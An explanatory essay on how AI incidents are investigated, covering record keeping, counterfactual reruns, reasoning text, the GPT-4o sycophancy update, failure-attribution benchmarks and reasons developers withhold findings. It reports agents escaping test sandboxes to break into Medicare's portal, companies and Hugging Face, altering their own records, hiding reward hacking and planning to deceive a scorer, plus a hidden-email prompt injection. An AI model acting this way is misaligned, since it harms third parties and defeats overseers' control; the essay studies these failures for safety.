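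The records may also have been deleted. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. They also report that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. If the firm discovers the leak after six weeks, the text the model received may no longer exist unless a law or contract required someone to keep it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer one from the start where agents handle riskier work such as purchases or financial decisions.

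### Rerunning the incident

An investigator can test whether the missing rule mattered by running the agent again with the rule in place. In a counterfactual rerun, the investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes one condition and lets it continue. Volvo did much the same when it simulated the Tempe collision with its own braking system switched on.

The rerun has to reproduce everything else: the model version, the scaffolding, the inbox, the state of the tools, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Because of that element of chance, the same agent with the same inbox may leak the list on one run and not on the next, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator has to compare rates. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in a leak under the original conditions and p₀ the share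 after the change. The change then cuts leaks by

1 − p₀ / p₁

If the list leaks in 60 of 200 original runs and in 6 of 200 runs with the new rule, p₁ is 30 per cent, p₀ is 3 per cent, and the rule cuts leaks by about 90 per cent.

The cause of a rare failure is much harder to establish. Suppose the agent leaks the list in only 2 per cent of runs. Seeing 20 clean runs after adding the rule would be weak evidence that the rule worked, because the unchanged agent would produce 20 clean runs with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. An investigator would need 149 runs of the unchanged agent to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one leak. That many runs is practical for a task that lasts a minute, but much less so for one that lasts a day and interacts with other people's computers.

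A successful rerun supports the claim that the incident would have been less likely without the condition. It is weaker evidence about future incidents, because the next attacker will use different words, which may defeat the new rule. The investigator can test many wordings, but only those that somebody has thought of.

Reruns also work poorly for causes in training. An investigator can delete an email or switch on a filter before a rerun, but the effect of a batch of human ratings is spread through the model's weights and can't be removed afterwards. Finding that effect requires a controlled training experiment, in which a second model is trained without those ratings, and this is far more expensive than a rerun.

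The system may also no longer be available. Developers replace models often, and outsiders can't run a version once its developer withdraws it. They can test its successor, but if the failure doesn't recur, that may only mean that the developer has fixed the fault or that the new model reacts differently. The developer can still rerun the old version if it has kept the weights, scaffolding and settings. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to set up secure programmes in which investigators can work with the same model version and environment as in the incident.

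### Reasoning text as evidence

The last row of the table depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Of all the records, this text comes closest to a statement of the model's motive. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping software tests. This was a case of reward hacking, getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

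The same research found that when developers penalise a model during training for reasoning about reward hacking, the model can learn to hide the behaviour. The absence of a bad plan from the chain of thought may therefore be a result of that training. Even without such training, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues note, citing 2023 work by Turpin and others.

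Suppose the email agent's log contains the sentence "The user wants the client list sent to the accountant." Read literally, it means the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user. But the hidden text may have caused the action regardless, and the sentence may just have been a plausible thing to write before it. The two explanations call for different fixes. If the model did confuse the two sources, clearly marking outside text should reduce the leaks, and a rerun with the marking can test that. The logged sentence is then useful as a source of a testable hypothesis, whether or not it was accurate.

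Reasoning text is also better evidence that a model had a plan than that it had none. If a model writes out a scheme and then carries it out, the text is a strong lead on the cause. But when the text contains nothing suspicious, the model may just have learned not to write its plans down. The same caution applies to the transcripts of the agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

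### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. 500 million people a week could encounter the model through ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain the failure, and it already had the training set-up, test results and usage data that an outside investigator would have had to request.

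OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, copied to the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller and more complicated account.

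The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. Its most specific explanation concerned a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. At this stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

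Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 2w > 1 − w, or when w exceeds one-third. Below that weight, the ratings do no visible harm. When w is just under one-third, a small further increase in favor of flattery from any source reverses the preference, and whichever change came last looks like the cause.

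The simplest test, removing one change at a time, fails when changes interact in this way. If any two of three changes are enough to make the model sycophantic, removing one leaves the other two, so the model stays sycophantic and each change appears harmless. To find the pattern, OpenAI would have had to train a model for every combination of changes and test each for sycophancy, which means 2³ = 8 models for three changes. OpenAI did not report doing this. About memory, it said only that it had seen cases in which memory made the effects worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

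A company that keeps all its records can also lack the measurement that would have shown a fault developing. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing which change was responsible, because the rollback removed all of them. The rollback was also a crude counterfactual test. The earlier model gave more balanced answers, so the cause was very probably in the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it did not name a specific correction to the reward signals.

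Most of the lasting changes concerned the release process. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes run an opt-in trial first, and announce even subtle updates. The evidence for these changes is stronger than the evidence for any single training cause, because OpenAI knew which test it lacked and which warning it had overruled. At Tempe, the evidence was stronger for the technical causes.

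### Finding the decisive error in a log

An agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step where the run went wrong, a task they call automated failure attribution. A correct answer locates the error but doesn't explain why the agent made it, so it is only a starting point for the investigator.

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues set the task of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked both. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives Who&When's best results for finding the exact step as 25.5 per cent on one part of the collection and 8.8 per cent on the other. Stronger general models helped unevenly. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro found the step in 29.5 per cent of the runs by automatically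 generated teams of agents, but in only 9.7 per cent of those by hand-built teams, even when it had the correct solution to the agents' task.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of the newer tests. It contains 1,140 failures by agents doing ordinary work such as repairing software and planning trips, with an average of 156 steps per run. The paper's own method first picks out suspicious steps, then checks earlier instructions to see whether the error was already there. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, it identified the exact step in 24.1 per cent of runs, against 13.2 per cent for the best rival method, and came within five steps in 37.4 per cent. Even with recent and capable models, it missed the exact step in more than two-thirds of a 200-run subset, identifying it in 30.0 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 per cent with Kimi K3.

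Part of the difficulty is the question itself, since people often disagree about which step caused a failure. When two of the project's human annotators read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped cases they couldn't resolve. People agree more on some tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement among three annotators of 0.91 on τ²-Bench, where agents gather information by talking with a user, and 0.67 on longer software repairs.

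Researchers also disagree about which error counts as decisive. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the LongRCA rules, the decisive error is the first agent's, because the second only passed it on. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the second agent, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. Both answers are reasonable, but they point to different repairs. A fault tree would include both failures without marking either as decisive.

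Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failure deliberately. Liu, Xi and colleagues did this for *Who&When Pro* (2026). They replayed the start of a successful run exactly, injected an error at a chosen step and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases where the injected error turned success into failure, so each label rests on a counterfactual rerun. This method produced 12,326 failures.

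Scores on these failures are higher, but some of the gain is an artefact of how the errors were injected. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of the runs, all by one text-game agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the injected error in 56 to 59 per cent of them. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately, and so could not compare steps, found it in all 311. The injection had left marks, such as the agent's reasoning text stopping right after the error, which happened in 310 of the runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. A company that bought such a tool because of its benchmark score could find it nearly useless on a real failure.

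Natural failures give a fairer comparison. In another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier tied at 50.3 per cent overall, but on the 55 natural failures GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 54.5 per cent and the classifier scored 20.0. The two models' scores are well above the LongRCA results, though the sample is small and the task differs, since the model reads the run turn by turn and its first alarm counts as its answer. Position and format can also be strong clues to the right turn. On a separate set of 320 natural failures, a classifier that saw only features such as each turn's role, position and length picked the right turn 63.1 per cent of the time.

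Models score even lower when parts of the record are missing, which supports the framework of Ezell and colleagues. Chen and colleagues gave models 220 failed runs with different parts of the record removed. Their best method for reading a fixed log found the decisive step in 30.3 per cent of runs when the record was complete, including everything each agent received as input, but in only 17 per cent when it contained outputs alone. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspected step and test alternatives, the figure rose only slightly, to 33.3 per cent. In these tests, too, the model knew the correct answer to the original task.

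*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) used 216 planted faults to isolate how the contents of the record affect whether a failure's origin can be found. In each case, an automated workflow had to update one database entry, and the researchers inserted a valid reference to the wrong entry at a chosen component. Nothing looked wrong until a later component followed the reference. With the full record, five models located the origin in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, they still detected almost every failure but located the origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. Removing only the information about which reference each component had selected reduced the figure to zero for every model.

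Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs whose visible records were identical although the fault had begun in different places. The only correct answer was that the origin could not be determined from the record. Instructions to check the evidence before answering reduced how often three of the models named a single origin by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. The other two named one every time. The workflows were artificial and all the faults belonged to one family, so the percentages may not carry over to real incidents. The same ambiguity would still arise wherever a company logs that each tool ran and whether it succeeded, but not what the agent chose and what it had read before choosing.

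## Why those who hold the evidence seldom publish it

The public can learn the cause of an AI incident only if the company that holds the records notices the incident, pays for an investigation, writes down the findings and agrees to release them. Some companies stop at each of these steps, for reasons that range from well documented to only plausible.

Three cases from 2026 illustrate the delays. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines for an internal test. Three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that tests models for AI developers, ran the tests in the Anthropic and Google cases.

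| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Victims heard | Public disclosure | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | Partial: the agent's task and the weakness in the server, but not why the agent went past refusals |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one on 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Yes: test machines had internet access by mistake |
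| Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September, by the *Wall Street Journal*; Google then confirmed it | Yes, in outline: the same mistake in Irregular's tests |

Anthropic disclosed the intrusions by its Claude models six days after it found them. The public heard about the Medicare intrusion at least six weeks after OpenAI knew, and about Gemini's intrusions at least seven weeks after Google knew. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Most come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. The date of the announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Anthropic's dates come from Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026),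 and Gemini's come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

### Incidents that nobody notices

For about three months, Anthropic couldn't disclose that Claude had broken into real systems during tests, because it didn't know. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, it went looking because OpenAI had just revealed that its own models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. Two of the three organizations affected hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

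OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion nearly eight weeks later, in a similar search of old runs. The Australian government's systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might not have been discovered without the company's email.

The evidence for this reason is good, because developers and victims give the same account. Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain in the logs of developers that haven't searched them. One company's disclosure can prompt another to search, as OpenAI's did, so incidents at one developer may go undiscovered if another stays silent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urges other laboratories to do the same kind of review.

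Reporting laws have not made up for the shortage of published data. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports.

A warning can also go unnoticed. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in the public tips inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on the fifth day. The prime minister's office heard after nine days.

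### The cost of an inquiry

OpenAI estimated that its search cost more than US$500,000 a day. Its models were searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. The estimate came out while the company was under pressure to show that it took the problem seriously, but the amount of data makes a large bill believable.

Most of that money goes on finding incidents. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Explaining incidents costs more than finding them, especially when the suspected cause lies in training, and a hospital that bought its chatbot from someone else can't run training experiments at all.

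So cost is a good explanation for inquiries that never take place, but it does little to explain why companies withhold findings, since a company that has already paid for an inquiry can publish the result for almost nothing.

### What lawyers keep out of writing

Legal liability is the most closely studied reason, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), though that paper is about data breaches rather than AI. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose the invented firm whose email agent leaked its client list commissions a report, and the report concludes that requiring approval to send files would have prevented the leak. Clients suing the firm would want to use that conclusion as evidence.

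Attorney-client privilege and work-product immunity may keep the evidence from the other side in a lawsuit. The privilege covers confidential communications made to give or get legal advice, including those with consultants whom a lawyer brings in to help. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A court can override this immunity if the other side has a substantial need for the material and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship.

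Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and plaintiffs can often obtain the event logs. But a company can protect its written analysis of which failure let the incident happen, or decide never to write one.

Both protections depend on the purpose of the investigation. After an incident, a company wants both legal advice and a repair, and a court must decide which was the main reason for the investigation. Judges look at who hired the investigators and when, who supervised and paid them, what the report contains and who read it. A report that recommends repairs and goes to the engineers looks like ordinary business, so the features that make it useful for preventing the next incident also weaken its legal protection.

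The bank Capital One learned this in 2020. The year before, someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million of its customers. A day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report was close to a root cause analysis, with a timeline, an assessment of which defences had failed, and a list of repairs. Debevoise received it first and passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

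When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court also cited the bank's existing contract with Mandiant and the number of employees who had received the report.

Schwarcz and his co-authors held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator said that under 5 per cent of cases produced a formal report, because a report would have to "document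 all the screw ups".

When lawyers do allow a report, they help write it. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine repairs, the client makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence. US federal evidence rules limit the use of repairs made after an incident as proof of earlier fault, but they may not protect a list of repairs that the client decided against.

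The forensic reports that do get written are also disproportionately about well-run companies, because lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when a company had been breached despite strong defences, and several avoided one when the findings were bad. Insurers could compare causes across many clients, but they almost never receive the reports. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them photograph the slides.

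The interviewees disagreed about how much harm this does. Many lawyers thought a spoken briefing gave clients the guidance they needed. Investigators objected that staff leave, that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone, and that lawyers garble technical advice when they pass it on. Some lawyers agreed with the investigators.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found some participants through other participants, took notes instead of recording the interviews, and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Still, 23 lawyers described their own work, which is good evidence that the practice exists. As a remedy, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer leads it, and a duty to disclose specified forensic evidence.

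The law applies directly to AI developers, at least in the United States, and the intrusions in the table were security breaches as well as AI incidents. Developers face legal exposure elsewhere too. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, an Australian taskforce will consider whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime. A developer may also have more to fear from putting the cause in writing than Capital One had. An outsider attacked the bank, whereas a developer that explains an intrusion by its agent is describing a fault in its own product.

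Other parts of the pattern may not apply to AI incidents. Cyber insurers steer breached companies towards specialised law firms, some of which handle thousands of cases a year by formula, and the interviews offer no evidence of a similar business for AI. A developer's engineers also have to understand a failure in detail before they can retrain the model, which is difficult without writing anything down. Their notes to one another would be hard to protect, since such privileges generally cover only communications with outside professionals. The interviews were about data breaches, so they can't show whether this would leave plaintiffs with more to find or lead engineers to write less.

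The study found little sign that fear of discovery had stopped companies from testing their defences before a breach. If AI developers behave the same way, this fear threatens explanations of incidents much more than safety tests before release. Developers do sometimes publish causes. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's account of its intrusions both discussed them, and each appeared about a week after the company had recognised the problem.

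Reports to regulators face a similar obstacle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It concludes that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reporting by the companies whose reports would be most useful.

### Reputation and the choice of explanation

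A company's fear for its reputation is hard to separate from its fear of lawsuits, because both lead it to disclose less. The evidence on reputation is mostly indirect. Google in effect told ETV Bharat's readers that there had been nothing to announce, because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google informed the three companies and considered them unharmed. Other developers with models in similar tests still had good reason to want to know that Gemini had guessed a real company's password and used it, even if, on Google's view, the episode was closer to a near miss than to an AI incident.

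Anthropic and Irregular attributed these intrusions to accidental internet access. This is a good candidate for a root cause, because the models could not have reached the real companies without it. It is also the explanation that least implicates the models. Anthropic called its case closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Google likewise did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment.

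The open connection doesn't explain why the models behaved differently once they had used it. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was probably real, but carried on. In some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic volunteered this detail, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

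OpenAI could not point to such a mistake in the Medicare case, because its agent was supposed to be using the internet. The company told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend" (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), which describes the event without explaining it. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can test whether those safeguards would have stopped the agent.

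Anthropic's disclosure in July was voluntary in that no outsider had yet reported the intrusions. The company reported a fourth in September, after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, though the timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the report. OpenAI also notified Services Australia voluntarily. Australia was still considering whether to require reports of such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement.

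Victims can also want an incident kept quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and a minister's staff wanted to know whether the company would make the incident public. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's announcement, and OpenAI was not solely responsible for that part of the delay.

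Slow notification is common in ordinary data breaches too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them (71 per cent), the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the portal.

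### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Trade secrets are a plausible reason for withholding causes that lie in training. A full explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy would have had to include how OpenAI weighs its reward signals, which its rivals would like to know. Schwarcz and colleagues also note a concern that sharing information with the US government could accidentally expose proprietary material. None of this proves that a developer has withheld a particular cause to protect a secret, and trade secrets are a weak explanation when the cause is a test machine with an open internet connection.

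User privacy is a sound reason not to publish raw logs, since a chatbot's log may contain someone's medical history or private messages. But a developer can usually describe a cause without reproducing the conversation, or show the log to an investigator who must keep it confidential. In all three cases in the table, the agents were working on tests, so the developers had no customers' conversations to protect. The sensitive material belonged to the victims. For example, Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Protecting such data is a good reason to leave a victim unnamed, but not to withhold the cause of the incident.

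Security can justify a delay in publishing, but usually a short one. OpenAI's email described a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. Anyone who read that description while the portal was online could have tried it. After Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, publishing the weakness became much less dangerous.

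The same concern for security was a reason to tell the agency sooner. For at least four weeks OpenAI knew of a weakness that others could have found and used, while the people able to fix it did not. OpenAI explained that it was still "validating and investigating the facts". Some caution is reasonable, since first accounts can be badly wrong, as they were at Tempe. But Services Australia could switch off the portal without knowing why the agent had behaved as it did. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform the people affected even when its information was incomplete.

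## What the Hugging Face investigation established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has explained this incident in far more detail than the Medicare intrusion. On 26 August it published a technical report, and outside researchers it had invited in published their own. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

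The reports leave little doubt about what the agents did, but why they did it is less clear. Only OpenAI has examined how training might have produced the behaviour.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside researchers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They wrote up their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Only the first visit, which lasted two days, was in the original plan. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

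The team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

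For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on that last visit. If the team had stopped after the planned two days, it would probably have attributed different aims to the agents.

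The researchers checked how complete the final set was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimate that the set captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had taken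 part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it sometimes misled them. Sol also missed the decisive step in most of its LongRCA runs.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on its seven questions with the team. Almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards, or OpenAI's remedies.

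OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty verbatim passages of reasoning text, whereas the private version of the report had over a hundred. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property. Trade secrets were only a plausible reason for withholding training causes in the cases above, but here a developer withheld training information on those grounds. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mark.

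### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to the spring. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents without internet access, a task OpenAI had not meant to make impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked one of the few things it could reach, a server that supplied agents with software packages, but the attack failed. On 12 May another agent, which needed a protein database file it could not get, left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using the server to get onto the internet.

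OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were passing messages through the server | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
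| 5 July | The server had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, closed the weakness and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and on 20 July connected them with Hugging Face |

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board that afternoon. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. On 11 July agents used such credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on those systems. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period the investigation covered, and about 700 joined the attack. They copied private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

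Separate records from two companies support this sequence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When told, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its own systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

Some gaps and discrepancies remain, though none changes the order of events. The agents altered parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the alterations the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The reports also differ on details, such as whether the agent that found the credentials on 10 July had two working sets or fourteen.

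OpenAI's repair of the server was also an unintended test of what caused the behaviour. The company closed the weakness that gave agents administrator control, withdrew the login they shared and erased the old messages. If any of those conditions had been the root cause, the behaviour should have stopped, but agents found another way onto the internet within a day of the tests restarting. The repair removed one means of escape but not whatever led the agents to look for one.

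### Tasks that nobody could solve

The hacking tests came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks the agent to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included some programs for which this is impossible, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898, or 22 per cent, that no model had ever solved.

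Neither figure is an exact count of impossible tasks. An unsolved task may only be very hard, and a model may have obtained the flag for an impossible one by some other route. But the connection with the message board is strong, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there came from the unsolved 22 per cent. Compared with a solved task, an unsolved one was more likely to come up on the board by a factor of

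(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Longer reasoning could explain part of this. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them to reason for longer, and an agent with an impossible task is likely to use all the reasoning it is allowed. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving agents equally long runs on solvable and impossible tasks, or by repeating the whole test without the impossible ones, but it reports neither experiment.

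The events in May strengthen the case, because agents also couldn't complete the spreadsheet and protein file tasks as intended. Those tasks were part of training rather than testing and had nothing to do with hacking, yet the agents turned to the same server. The choice of benchmark probably made matters worse, because agents working on ExploitGym often thought of downloading other versions of a program or looking up instructions, and both led them to the package server.

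OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym's contribution, while the inquiry's other six questions closely matched ones that METR had already published. The evidence supports the finding that ExploitGym was at fault, although a fault in someone else's benchmark is a convenient finding for a developer. OpenAI's report also contains findings about its own training that are much less convenient for the company.

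### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In an early account of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report also classifies the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues had a fuller set of transcripts and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had got the flag. They set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

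The team's count of stated motives is weaker evidence than this chain of events. An analysis agent labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, with as many labels for each as applied:

| Motive found in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
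| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to show which motive came first, and the team had no time to check the labels carefully. The team's better argument is that many of the agents had little use for an answer key, because they were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution and the board already had a way of producing flags.

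The two readings suggest different fixes. Moving answer keys out of reach would help if the agents wanted answers, but would do little if they wanted to know how the scorer worked. The agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the test was a contributing factor. Correcting it might have prevented the attack, but they would probably still have cheated without being noticed.

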